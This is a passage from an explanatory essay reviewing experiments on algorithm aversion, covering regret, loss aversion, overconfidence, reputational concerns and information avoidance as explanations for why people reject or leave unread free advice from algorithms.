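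van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, changed the amount of regret that people could expect. More people swapped when the ticket came in a sealed envelope, which prevented them from anticipating regret. More people also swapped when the experimenters made *not* swapping easier to regret. In both cases the effect on people's choices ran through the regret they anticipated. The sealed envelope resembles an unread recommendation, since both spare a person a comparison that she would rather not make. The other change resembles a rise in *M*, which pushes people towards taking the offer.

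In 2007, after four studies with 301 people, the psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich gave a different explanation, which Mind Hacks' *Why are people reluctant to exchange lottery tickets?* (2008) summarises. Thinking about swapping a ticket makes people picture their original ticket winning, and because the picture is vivid, the win seems more likely. By this reasoning, someone who considers dropping A might start to feel that A is probably right, and would then keep it because of that belief.

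Yet four-fifths of the engineering students had said that all tickets were equally likely to win. Improbable Research's *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (2010) quotes Risen and Gilovich's answer to whether people really believe that giving a ticket away makes it more likely to win: "Yes and no." A person may give the correct odds when asked and still act on a feeling that contradicts them. This makes it harder to separate belief from distaste by asking people how sure they are, as the test for refusing to follow advice would require.

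### Do people see these feelings coming?

A person deciding whether to look at advice has to predict how she will feel afterwards. If she doesn't foresee *L*, she expects looking to be worth £8. She looks, sees "B" and then finds she can't bring herself to drop A. Most of the brokerage customers who accepted the free portfolio advice also ignored it, although they may have had other reasons.

Imas, Sadoff and Samek tested whether people foresee their own loss aversion. In their first experiment, 83 people had 90 seconds to move sliders to a marked position on a computer screen. Some were promised a T-shirt if they did well enough, while others received the T-shirt first and had to return it if they fell short. The terms are equivalent, but people who could lose the T-shirt completed 17.3 sliders on average, compared with 15.4 for the others.

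People who knew that the threat of a loss would make them work harder than they liked should have preferred to earn the T-shirt at the end. In a second experiment, 85 people chose between doing the task and taking between $0 and $5. On average, they gave up $2.54 to work under the threat of losing the T-shirt and $1.76 to work towards earning it. If they had not foreseen the difference, they would have given up about the same amount for both.

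Imas and colleagues suggest that people foresee loss aversion and use it to make themselves work harder. The evidence is thin, since the finding that more loss-averse people liked the threat of a loss more could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). If they are right, people don't always avoid a feeling they expect to be painful. Someone who knows she trusts her hunches too much might even look at advice because she expects to feel bad about ignoring it.

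Other studies differ on which contract people prefer. Imas and colleagues cite one in which people preferred earning a bonus to risking its loss, and another in which they preferred the reverse. They also cite experiments in which people who did not yet own a mug underestimated the price they would ask for it once they owned it. By analogy, a person who has not yet settled on an answer may underestimate how attached to it she will become.

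People can make the opposite mistake and expect a loss to hurt more than it does. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues argue in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that people make this mistake because they are good at explaining losses away and don't realise that they will do so. A person who refuses to look at advice acts on the feelings she predicts, so she could be avoiding a regret that would hardly have troubled her.

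### Being nearly right

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti's 2020 paper *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* reports nine studies with 4,820 participants and concludes that people have *diminishing sensitivity* to forecasting error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12, as Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains. This account does not depend on attachment to one's own answer or to the recommendation.

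This idea also has a parallel in prospect theory, where each extra pound of loss hurts less than the one before. Here the reference point is a perfect forecast, so every error is a loss. Suppose the pain of an error equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 1 causes a pain of 1 each time. A person whose own forecasts are exactly right half the time and off by 3 the other half feels an average pain of 0.87. She prefers her own forecasts, although her average error is 1.5 and the algorithm's is 1.

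Dietvorst and Bharti found that people choose the forecaster that seems most likely to give a near-perfect answer. In one set of tasks, the algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but the researchers varied how unpredictable the outcomes were. As the outcomes became less predictable, the algorithm was less likely to be exactly right, and more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

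Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the idea further. In one experiment, 502 people watched two models make forecasts and then chose one to set their bonus, which shrank with the square of the model's error. One model was exactly right on six of nine questions and badly wrong on the rest, while the other spread its errors more evenly. The second model would have earned them about six cents more on average, out of a maximum of $1.21, but 87% chose the first.

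But people care about more than perfect forecasts. In another experiment, 92% preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was sometimes perfect but usually off by four or eight.

Dietvorst also let people choose between their own forecast and a model's after 20 practice rounds. For one group the model was always off by one. For the other it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half, which earned the same bonus on average. Only 36% of the first group chose the model, compared with 51% of the second, so riskier errors made people more willing to use it. People's own forecasts were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model in the practice rounds.

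People may also judge an algorithm against a target. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm did not usually meet their goal and kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better.

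In these experiments people chose whose forecast would decide their bonus, so the results are about delegating. Diminishing sensitivity could also discourage someone from moving halfway towards an algorithm's estimate, because she would give up her chance of being exactly right in exchange for a smaller average error. But it gives her no reason to avoid seeing the estimate, since she can still submit her own. It also doesn't apply to the two-answer question, where all errors are equally bad and the best choice is the answer more likely to be right.

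## What have experiments on losses and recommendations found?

No published experiment seems to have shown that people turn down free advice from an algorithm because following it feels like a loss. To show this, researchers would have to offer the advice at no charge, leave people free to ignore it, and trace the refusals to that feeling. Some experimenters have let people refuse a free algorithm but have not asked how they felt about it. Others have threatened people with losses or asked them about regret, but mostly when people had to see the advice.

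### A free adviser for setting prices

The closest match is the pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, in which 300 people ran imaginary firms in pairs. In each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised customers, none of whom would pay more than 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices matched. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 points. If one dropped to 3, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. Each round had a 95% chance of leading to another, so a firm that undercut its rival could expect retaliation.

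In simulations, the algorithm had learned to recommend a price of 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and a price of 1 otherwise. Undercutting a rival who follows this rule earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, a total of 210, whereas charging 4 in both rounds earns 240.

The algorithm gave free advice to 100 of the participants. They could switch it on at the start of each of five games, and it then filled in a price that they could overwrite. They switched it on 82% of the time. Another 100 could use the algorithm only by letting it set all their prices for the whole game, which they did 53% of the time.

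People declined a free adviser in nearly one game in five. The researchers describe using it as costless, and their closing survey asked about trust in algorithms but not about regret. Some people may simply not have needed the adviser. Everyone had played 15 practice rounds against the algorithm, and its rule is easy to copy. Anyone who had worked out the rule had no more use for the adviser than the film fan had for the AI's answer.

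The overrides are easier to explain. A participant who charges 4 when her rival charges 3 earns nothing. The algorithm then recommends a price of 1 for the next round and, if the rival also drops to 1, a return to 4. Participants tended to accept the price of 1 but didn't learn to return to 4 afterwards. Returning to 4 earns 120 if the rival does the same and nothing if she doesn't, while a price of 2 earns 120 if the rival charges either 3 or 4.

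Participants also had little idea whether their rival was using the algorithm. On average, they put the chance at 59% when the rival was using it and 46% when she wasn't. Following the advice therefore risked losing real money, so even someone with no attachment to her own price would have hesitated.

People also earned less when the adviser was available. In the last game, customers paid 3.12 on average when neither firm had access to an algorithm and 2.22 when both could switch on the adviser. With 60 customers, the two firms together earned about 187 points a round without the adviser and 133 with it. Free advice can therefore do harm when a competitor gets it as well. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that nobody else reacts to what a person learns.

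### Advice to charge less

Following advice can feel more directly like a loss when the advice is to ask for less money. Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool suggests nightly rates, which hosts can override. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from Smith School of Business, cites practitioners who say hosts resist the tool because people value what they own more than what others own, so the suggested rates look too low.

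In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024) had 363 business students play rental hosts. After learning that similar units had rented for $110 to $170 a night, the students set an initial price. A human or AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower one. The researchers designed every recommendation to raise expected revenue, but students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower the price than advice to raise it.

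Loss aversion could produce this result. Suppose a host has set a price of $150 and has a 60% chance of renting, so she expects $90. The adviser recommends $130, which would raise her chance to 75% and her expected revenue to $97.50. Over 100 nights, she would have rented on 60 of them anyway, and on those she gives up $20 each, or $1,200. On another 15 nights she rents only because of the lower price, which brings in $1,950. If she counts the $1,200 as a loss, she keeps her price whenever losses weigh more than 1.63 times as much as gains. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 607 estimates that puts the average weight between 1.8 and 2.1. With these invented but plausible figures, a host with average loss aversion would reject advice that earns her more.

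Advice to raise the price also involves a loss, because the flat will stand empty more often. Smith School of Business attributes the difference to people feeling a change in price more strongly than a change in the probability of a booking. That is plausible, but it means that whether a recommendation counts as a loss depends on which change the host notices more.

Beliefs might also account for the whole effect. The students had heard that similar units rented successfully at up to $170. A student who took this to mean that any price in the range would work had a good reason to accept advice to raise her price and reject advice to lower it, even if she was not loss averse. The experimenters could have separated the two explanations by asking each student how likely she thought the flat was to rent at each price. Jenkin and colleagues did have rational belief updating in mind, since they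 derived their hypothesis from Bayesian choice as well as from loss aversion.

Advice to lower the price put students off less when it came from an AI, perhaps because they thought an AI was better at a task based on data. If the host in the example trusted the adviser more, she too would be less put off, because she would expect more extra nights from the lower price, and those could outweigh the $20 she gave up on the others.

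Students could also ask for an explanation before settling on a final price. Only about half did, and fewer asked the AI than the human. Many of those who asked kept their first price. Attachment to a price can't explain why students didn't ask, because they could have heard an explanation and still kept their price. The researchers suspect that students did not expect to understand the AI's explanation.

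### Threatening people with a loss

Other researchers have changed the stakes instead of the advice. In their experiments, a bad result costs people money they already have, and the loss is the same whether they relied on an algorithm, another person or themselves. Unlike the rental study, these experiments test whether any general dislike of losses leads people towards the better adviser or away from it.

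At Ostfalia University in Wolfsburg, 200 students did a tedious coding task for money. They then had to let either a robo-adviser or a human expert on capital markets make an investment decision for them, knowing how often each succeeded. Bizer and colleagues expected the students to favour the better one.

| Version | Pay for the coding task | Robo-adviser | Human expert | Share who chose the human |
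|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of gain | €2 | 70% chance of gaining €3 | 60% chance of gaining €3 | 9% |
| Threat of loss | €5, in cash | 30% chance of losing €3 | 40% chance of losing €3 | 23% |

In both versions, a student ends up with €4.10 on average with the robo-adviser and €3.80 with the expert. Yet the threat of loss more than doubled the share who picked the expert. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

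Loss aversion can't be the direct cause. If losses count twice as much as gains, the robo-adviser's lead of 30 cents feels like 60 cents in the loss version, so more students should have chosen it. Bizer and colleagues suggest instead that students saw losing hard-earned money as more serious, and that people avoid algorithms when the consequences are serious.

A simpler explanation is that some students picked the higher number. The better option has the higher percentage in the gain version (70 against 60) but the lower one in the loss version (30 against 40), so a careless student who did this in the loss version would have chosen the expert. This mistake could plausibly account for the 14 extra students out of 100 who chose the expert.

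In Bockstedt and Buckman's *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (2025), participants who earned money for doing a task well strongly preferred to delegate it to a human assistant, even after the experimenters had shown them that the AI did better. When participants instead lost money for doing it badly, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The pattern held for simpler and more complex tasks and for different sums of money.

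Bockstedt and Buckman present evidence that the threat made people more alert to the situation. This is a framing effect on delegation, not evidence that relying on the AI felt like a loss in either version. The threat also didn't make people fully sensible about accuracy. If the AI is the better assistant, people who delegate to it and to the other assistant at similar rates are still using the AI too little.

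Alertness can't explain the Wolfsburg result, since a more alert student had good reason to pick the robo-adviser. The results may differ partly because participants started with different preferences. In Wolfsburg only 9% chose the expert in the gain version, so a threat couldn't have lowered that figure much, whereas participants in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* began with a strong preference for the human that the threat could remove.

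Bizer and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Lin and others in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in a human's recommendations but not in a computer's. Evidence from Gurney, Miller and Pynadath suggests that, when making complex choices with an AI helper, some participants who saw their situation in terms of losses trusted the helper too much and chose worse as a result. Depending on the experiment, then, the threat of loss has increased people's use of an algorithm, reduced it or left it unchanged. These mixed results give little support to explanations of refusal that rely on loss aversion in this general sense.

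None of these four measured whether people would look at advice. The film quiz did, and people consulted the AI less when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues saw a similar change in whether people followed the AI's answers. In the version where those answers appeared without a click, money raised the share of right answers only among people who could see the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong. People seem to have copied the AI less when copying could cost them money.

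The quiz can't show that the threat of loss was responsible, because the same participants could also win ten cents. To test that, Marcoccia and colleagues would have needed a version that rewarded right answers without penalizing wrong ones.

### When more is at stake

Bizer and colleagues took their explanation from earlier work by members of the same group. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, described decisions with more and less serious consequences, and found that people avoided the algorithm more often when the consequences were more serious. They call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people lower their chance of success when success matters most. *When it really matters* (2026), a laboratory follow-up from the group, again found that people were less willing to use a visibly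 better algorithm when the decision was particularly important.

Decision theory implies the reverse. If the prize in the two-answer question rises from £10 to £1,000, the value of the advice to the 60% person rises from £2 to £200, so she has more reason to take it. Ordinary loss aversion doesn't help explain the finding either. The pain of dropping a right answer grows in proportion to the prize, so at either prize she rejects the advice only if losses count more than 2.67 times as much as gains. To fit the results of Filiz and colleagues, the pain of being wrong with the algorithm would have to grow faster than the stakes.

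Perhaps it does in matters like health. But people may also believe that algorithms are worse at serious tasks, whatever success rate an experimenter gives them. Bockstedt and Buckman found the same pattern at different sums of money, which hints that the seriousness of a decision depends more on its kind than on the amount at stake. In what Filiz and colleagues call a framing experiment, the description of the stakes changed whom people wanted to decide for them. Participants chose between an algorithm and a person, so the result is about delegating decisions. Someone who wouldn't leave a grave decision to a program might still want to hear its recommendation first.

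### Regret after following and after ignoring

The two reference-point accounts make claims about feelings, so researchers can ask people about them directly. Stachowicz and Idzikowska did so in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?* with 212 people recruited online for Kozminski University in Warsaw. Participants read three short stories, about buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, and imagined being the main character. In the airline story, the character gets free advice to wait before buying.

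Every story ended badly. In half of the groups, the character followed advice that proved wrong, and the ticket price went up, while in the others the character ignored advice that proved right. The adviser was an AI algorithm in some groups and a human expert in others. Participants then rated their regret from 1 to 5.

| Story | Regret after following wrong advice | Regret after ignoring right advice |
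|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Winter jacket | 3.94 | 3.69 |
| Shares | 4.02 | 4.33 |

The two kinds of regret are almost identical when averaged over the stories, at about 4.03 and 4.00. So *L* (the felt loss from dropping a right answer) and *M* (the felt loss from ignoring good advice) from the earlier example look about equal. This weakens the case that regret makes people reject good advice, because regret can keep the 60% person on A only if she would regret switching far more than staying.

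The shares story fits the second account best. In it, ignoring the advice meant a 35% loss, a missed 25% gain and no deposit for a mortgage, and it hurt more than following bad advice did. But the stories differed in many ways, and Stachowicz and Idzikowska used only one story for each subject, so they can't say which feature mattered.

A high regret score for ignoring advice also doesn't measure *M*, the extra pain of a bad result when a person had ignored good advice, compared with the same result when there had been no advice. Every participant read about a character who got advice, so the experiment can't show how much the airline customer would have regretted overpaying without any. The regret scores are also noisy, which can hide a real difference. The two questions behind each score agreed poorly with each other, with a reliability of between 0.26 and 0.51, where researchers usually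 want at least 0.7.

The stories were imaginary, but this matters less here than it would elsewhere, because people deciding whether to look at advice also act on regret they only imagine.

Participants also said whether they would take the source's advice next time. Those who had ignored right advice were more willing, at 3.75 out of 5, than those who had followed wrong advice, at 1.95. Anyone who learns from experience would answer this way, because the first group had just seen the adviser be right and the second had seen it be wrong. To find out whether people also learn to avoid the pain of ignoring a recommendation, the researchers would need some characters who followed good advice and some who ignored bad advice.

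People reported no more regret with the algorithm's advice than with the expert's. Overall, they were slightly less willing to use the algorithm's advice again (2.71 against 3.00 for the expert). But among those who had followed wrong advice, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that people punish an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's.

Participants were more disappointed after following an expert's bad advice than after ignoring an expert's good advice (3.71 against 3.28). With the algorithm, the two ratings were similar (3.47 and 3.54). People may feel let down by a human adviser but not by a program, although the difference in disappointment between following the expert's bad advice and following the algorithm's fell just short of statistical significance.

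*Till Tech Do Us Part* reports an experiment on betrayal aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more when it comes from someone one trusted. Betrayal aversion made people significantly less willing to delegate to human financial experts, and their reluctance cut their later earnings by 20%. The experiment found no betrayal aversion towards algorithmic experts and no loss in earnings. This is about the best evidence that relying on an adviser can carry an emotional burden large enough to lose people money. But the burden comes from relying on human advisers, so it should push people towards algorithms, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

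### Losing confidence

Advice might also leave a person less sure of herself, even after she has rejected it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an August 2026 paper in which Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School tested how people react when advice contradicts them. Their 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return, rated their confidence, and saw what they believed was an AI's estimate. In fact, the researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's own prediction. Participants then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

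Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected it. Perfectly rational people would also lose more confidence if they rejected the advice than if they took it. Someone who is 90% sure of A should be only 69% sure after an algorithm that is right 80% of the time recommends B, and she should still choose A. Someone who is 60% sure of A should switch to B, and she ends up 73% sure of it, which is more confident than she was before. The larger drop among people who rejected the advice could also be a sign of *M*, because someone who overrules a recommendation may go on worrying that it was right.

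Some participants behaved much like this. Salvador reports that among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those who were sure. That is a sensible way to use a second opinion and has little to do with losses. The study had no group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence may come from answering the same question twice.

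Even if people hate feeling unsure, this gives them a weak reason to refuse to look at advice, because a real adviser often agrees with them and leaves them surer than before. As with pride in an answer, losing confidence would have to hurt more than gaining it pleases for people to avoid advice. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants never had the chance to enjoy a gain, because the advice always disagreed with them.

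## What else could make free advice unwelcome?

The experiments on loss and regret leave many refusals unexplained. Most rival explanations require dropping one of the assumptions behind the theorem on free information, such as that looking takes no effort or that nobody reacts to what a person learns. Overconfidence can explain refusals without dropping any of them, because someone who meets every condition of the theorem can still turn down good advice if she overestimates how good her own answer is.

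### Being too sure of one's own answer

In the two-answer question, advice from the 80% algorithm is worth £2 to someone who is 60% sure of A and is right 60% of the time. Suppose she is still right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure. She then values the advice at nothing, so she doesn't look at it, and on average she wins £2 less per question than she could have. If she feels 75% sure, she values the advice at 50p, a quarter of what it is worth, and a few seconds of effort might be enough to put her off.

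In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, David Almog notes that economists usually blame overconfidence and similar errors when professionals underuse algorithms. He cites a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, and one by Angelova and others in which 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. These results fit overconfidence, but a judge might also overrule an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as protecting her reputation.

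One version of the film quiz allows a more direct check, because Marcoccia and colleagues asked 812 people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Version of the quiz | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% |
| AI available, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% |

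People without the AI judged their own performance almost perfectly on average. People who could consult it were very overconfident, so in this quiz overconfidence resulted from getting advice more than it led people to refuse it. The averages could still hide people who skipped the advice on a question where they wrongly felt sure.

The main weakness of overconfidence as an explanation is that it predicts indifference. Someone who is certain of her answer expects neither to gain nor to lose anything by looking at the advice, so she has no reason to avoid it. It also can't explain why some people in the 2015 forecasting experiments said the model was more likely to be exactly right and still bet on themselves.

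### Not bothering to look

The theorem assumes that looking at the advice takes no effort. A person who skips it to save effort is not avoiding information in the strict sense, but a researcher who counts clicks can't tell why the person skipped it.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, give an idea of how large this group might be, although they set out to measure something else. They started from a game by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007). A player chooses between option A, which pays her 60 cents, and option B, which pays her 50. One of the options also pays another participant 50 cents, and the other pays that participant 10. The player doesn't know which is which, but she can find out with one free click. When players knew that A paid the other person less, only about a third chose it. When they could choose whether to find out, about two-thirds made their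 choice without clicking.

Economists had often taken this gap as a sign that people avoid information to protect their self-image, since a player who doesn't know she is being selfish can take the extra ten cents with an easier conscience. Exley and Kessler tested this by giving the first player's money to somebody else, so that the decision-maker had nothing to gain for herself. In a second version, the first player got 50 cents from either option, which removed any conflict between the two players. In a third, people had to say whether they wanted the information before they could choose A or B. The table shows how many people in the online studies chose without looking.

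| Version | Decision-maker is one of the players | Both players are other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 65–72% | 52–55% |
| No conflict between the players | 44–47% | 43–45% |
| No conflict, and people must first say whether they want to look | 25% | 20% |

The top row implies that concern for self-image explains only 19 to 24% of the avoidance online. Among 222 students who played for ten times as much money, it explains 34%. The usual method, which compares the share who avoid information with the share who are selfish when informed, would have put the online figure at more than half.

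The lower rows are more relevant to free advice. When the players' interests don't conflict, nobody gains from ignorance, yet nearly half of the participants stayed ignorant. Making them answer the question first cut that share by about half. When participants could see which option was better for the second player, 92% picked it, so they were neither confused by the payoffs nor indifferent to other people.

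Random clicking can explain part of this. Suppose half of the participants press buttons at random and the rest always look. With one button for looking and one for not looking, 25% will fail to look, which matches the lowest figure in the first column. With three buttons (A, B and "reveal"), two of which skip the information, 33% will fail to look. In fact 47% did, so at least 14 points must come from something else, such as a wish to skip the extra screen.

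In most experiments on free advice, as in the three-button version, the participant can type her answer and move on without deciding whether she wants the advice. In the film quiz, people left between about a tenth and a quarter of the answers unopened, depending on the version, and a fair share of those refusals could be due to inattention. The comparison is imperfect because the information in Exley and Kessler's game only helped someone else, and people probably pay more attention when their own bonus depends on it.

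Effort is a less convincing explanation when the advice would save work. A person who copies a recommendation doesn't have to solve the problem herself, so laziness should often make her more eager to see it. Effort also doesn't explain why people in the film quiz asked for fewer answers when money was at stake.

### Looking as if one needs help

The theorem also assumes that nobody else reacts, but at work somebody usually does. In Weitzner's model, a worker predicts one of two outcomes for a manager, who can also see what the algorithm recommends. Half of the workers are high-skill and have better information than the algorithm, and half are low-skill and have worse information. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager doesn't, and every worker wants the manager to think she is high-skill.

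The firm would do best if low-skill workers always followed the algorithm and high-skill workers always used their own judgment. But then only high-skill workers would override the algorithm, so an override would be proof of skill even if the forecast turned out wrong. Low-skill workers would therefore have a reason to override it too, and the more often they did, the less an override would prove. In equilibrium, a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm expects the same reputation from following it as from overriding it.

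If low-skill workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 80% and high-skill workers 90%, figures like those in the two-answer question, the model implies that low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only about 45% of disagreements. They are then right about 69% of the time, compared with the 80% they could reach by always following it. In Weitzner's own example, the three accuracies are 55%, 60% and 62%. Low-skill workers then follow the algorithm in fewer than 2% of disagreements, and the workforce as a whole is right 58.5% of the time, less often than the algorithm alone.

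Weitzner cites as evidence a 2013 study by Shaffer and others in which patients thought less of doctors who used computerised recommendations. But reputation can also push people towards an algorithm. Almog cites work by Alex Albright suggesting that a recommendation shields judges from blame when they make a visible mistake. A low-skill worker who fears blame more than she hopes for promotion might therefore follow the algorithm every time.

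Nobody in the model has a reason to leave advice unread, either. The manager sees the recommendation whatever the worker does, so the worker loses nothing by reading it and then overriding it. And most laboratory participants are anonymous and will never meet the researchers again, so they have no reputation to protect.

Almog tested whether people care how they look to others even when it has no consequences. In the experiment with the 85% accurate algorithm and the final video call, 220 Americans sorted blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear and bicycle. Half knew that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the algorithm's answer and compare them with the average participant.

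When the algorithm disagreed with them, people in the ordinary group switched to its answer 79% of the time, and people who expected a review did so about 7 percentage points less often. Final accuracy was 80.9% in the ordinary group and 78.2% in the review group, a difference that cost people in the review group about 13 cents each in expected bonus. Almog calculates that the answers they kept because of the review were right only about a quarter of the time. Both groups did equally well on their first guesses, so the review changed how people used the advice, not how hard they tried beforehand. More people in the review group also said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 against 27).

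This is good evidence that people will accept a small loss to avoid looking dependent on an AI. But it leaves most of the underuse unexplained, since people who expected no review still rejected about a fifth of the recommendations that contradicted them. White participants didn't respond to the review, while the drop among other participants was about 10 points larger. Almog had not planned this comparison as a main test, and the groups were small, so it needs repeating. Because the recommendations appeared automatically, the experiment can't show whether people would avoid opening them, although a click that leaves a record could be just as embarrassing.

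### Advice that is hard to ignore

The theorem assumes that a person who has read the advice can still decide as she would have without it. Neth argues that if she expects the advice to sway her against her better judgment, she may be right not to read it. The five film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, with 3,132 participants in all, show how strongly advice can sway people.

The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so people gained nothing by relying on it. Without the AI and with no money at stake, people said "I don't know" on 17 to 44% of questions, depending on the experiment. When they could ask the AI, or when its answer appeared automatically, they said it on 1 to 6%.

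People with the AI replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, and they also gave fewer right ones. Without money at stake, they were right on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for people with no AI, so some must have dropped answers that they would otherwise have got right.

Putting ten cents at stake on each answer helped somewhat. Requests for the AI's answers fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and by slightly more in the next. In the second experiment, "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8% among people who could consult the AI, compared with 41% among those who couldn't. Under the payment rule, people who could consult the AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while those who couldn't lost about 3.

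Participants may have copied the AI's answers because they trusted it too much, not because they couldn't ignore advice once they had seen it. Most people know that AI systems answer film questions well, and other models that the researchers checked often got five of the six questions right. A participant who believed this AI was just as accurate would be sensible to trust it over her own hazy memory, even though her belief was false. The effect of money supports this explanation, because people who couldn't ignore the answers would not have resisted them better for ten cents. The researchers could have tested it by telling some participants that the answers were usually wrong and seeing whether they still copied them.

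Fear of being swayed also explains few of the skipped clicks. People who could choose still opened more than four of the six answers on average, so most of them evidently didn't see the danger. People requested fewer answers when money was at stake, perhaps partly out of such caution, but they may equally have doubted the AI or decided to think harder.

### Not wanting to hear it

Another assumption is that beliefs are neither pleasant nor painful. Golman and colleagues tested this by asking people to recognise emotions from faces in 40 photographs. They then showed each person two scores, one of them her real one, and offered to reveal which was right if she did a boring three-minute task for no pay. People were more willing to do the task when they could expect good news.

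The same researchers found that feelings also draw people towards information. In another experiment, 475 people failed to solve a picture puzzle and so could no longer win a prize. Finding out the solution took ten clicks, but only 32 people never clicked. For a neutral question like the colour of a football kit, curiosity is probably stronger than dread. That would help to explain why people opened most of the AI's answers in the film quiz when nothing was at stake.

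The information in these experiments had no practical use. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (*Heads in the Sand*, 2025) offered people information that was free, unpleasant and useful. They told 465 participants in Nottingham that everyone in their group might have to listen to distressing screams through headphones at the end of the session. Each person could find out at once whether the screams were coming or wait until the end. Each person who chose to find out at once lowered the volume of any screams by 2 points out of 100 for the whole group.

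In their model, a person avoids finding out if

$$v\big(p\,b+(1-p)\,g\big) \;>\; p\,v(b+\Delta)+(1-p)\,v(g)$$

Here *g* is the value of the good outcome, *b* is the value of the bad one if she stays ignorant, *p* is the probability of the bad one, and Δ is how much knowing improves it. The function *v* describes how it feels to look forward to an outcome. Suppose silence is worth 100, screams are worth 0, each is equally likely, and *v* is the square root. Not knowing feels like √50, or about 7.1. If knowing would raise the value of the screams to 10, finding out feels like 10 half the time and 3.2 the other half, an average of 6.6. She therefore prefers not to know, although knowing would make her better off by 5 points on average. She wants to know only if doing so improves the bad outcome by more than about 17 points.

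Sonderegger and colleagues told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier session had avoided the information and told other groups that 20% had. In the groups given the higher figure, 33% chose to wait, compared with 24% in the others. People who heard the higher figure also expected to feel worse on learning that the screams were coming, but no different on learning that they weren't. This suggests dread, because a wish to fit in wouldn't explain why they expected only the bad news to feel worse.

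The researchers asked each person whether they would want the information for every possible number of others avoiding it. About 42% always wanted to know and just under 9% never did. For about 40%, the choice depended on what others did. Half of them avoided the information when many others did, and the other half when few did. The model can produce the second pattern for a person with a reference point. If enough others stay ignorant, she already expects an outcome below her reference point, so knowing about the screams for certain adds little pain.

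So between a quarter and a third of people will turn down free, useful information about something they dread. Each person had little to gain from looking, since one person's choice changed the volume by only 2 points, and more people might have looked if the benefit had been larger. The information was also about a coming ordeal, which makes it more like a medical result than a recommended price. The bad news in most advice is that the person's own answer was wrong, and people seem to mind that much less, as an experiment on a packing problem shows below.

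### Keeping the decision

The theorem assumes that people care about the outcome, not who decided it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz challenged this in a 2014 experiment where people could keep a decision or hand it to another player. Most demanded better terms for handing it over than the money at stake could justify, so they seemed to value the right to decide for its own sake.

Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) used investment problems to reach the conclusion in their title, *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*. The two findings are compatible if people like being in charge but dislike the thinking it involves. In that case, the wish to decide would be strongest in easy decisions, where advice is least useful, and weakest in hard ones, where an algorithm could help most.

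The wish to decide for oneself explains refusals to delegate much better than refusals to look at advice, because someone who reads a recommendation can still make her own decision. In the pricing experiment, people were much more willing to switch on an adviser they could overrule than to let the same algorithm set their prices. That fits a taste for control, but it also fits a sensible wish to be able to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Neither motive explains why some people declined the adviser they could overrule. Some of them may want the answer to be entirely their own, like the students who said they wanted to compete against the dot-motion algorithm.

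### A free aid for a packing problem

In *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues ran an online experiment on two motives for leaving advice unopened. Advice might show people they were wrong, or it might tempt them to be selfish. The 842 decision-makers were mostly students and were about 23 years old on average.

Each participant ran an imaginary machine that could make 100 units, and chose which of ten customer orders to accept. Every order had a size, a revenue and a penalty for turning it down. The score was the total revenue minus the penalties, and 2.5 points were worth a euro. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, because it involves choosing what to pack into a limited space. Ten orders allow 1,024 possible selections. The obvious method is to accept the highest-paying orders that fit, which uses exactly 100 units and brings in 17 points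 of revenue but incurs 21 points in penalties, so a participant who does this earns nothing.

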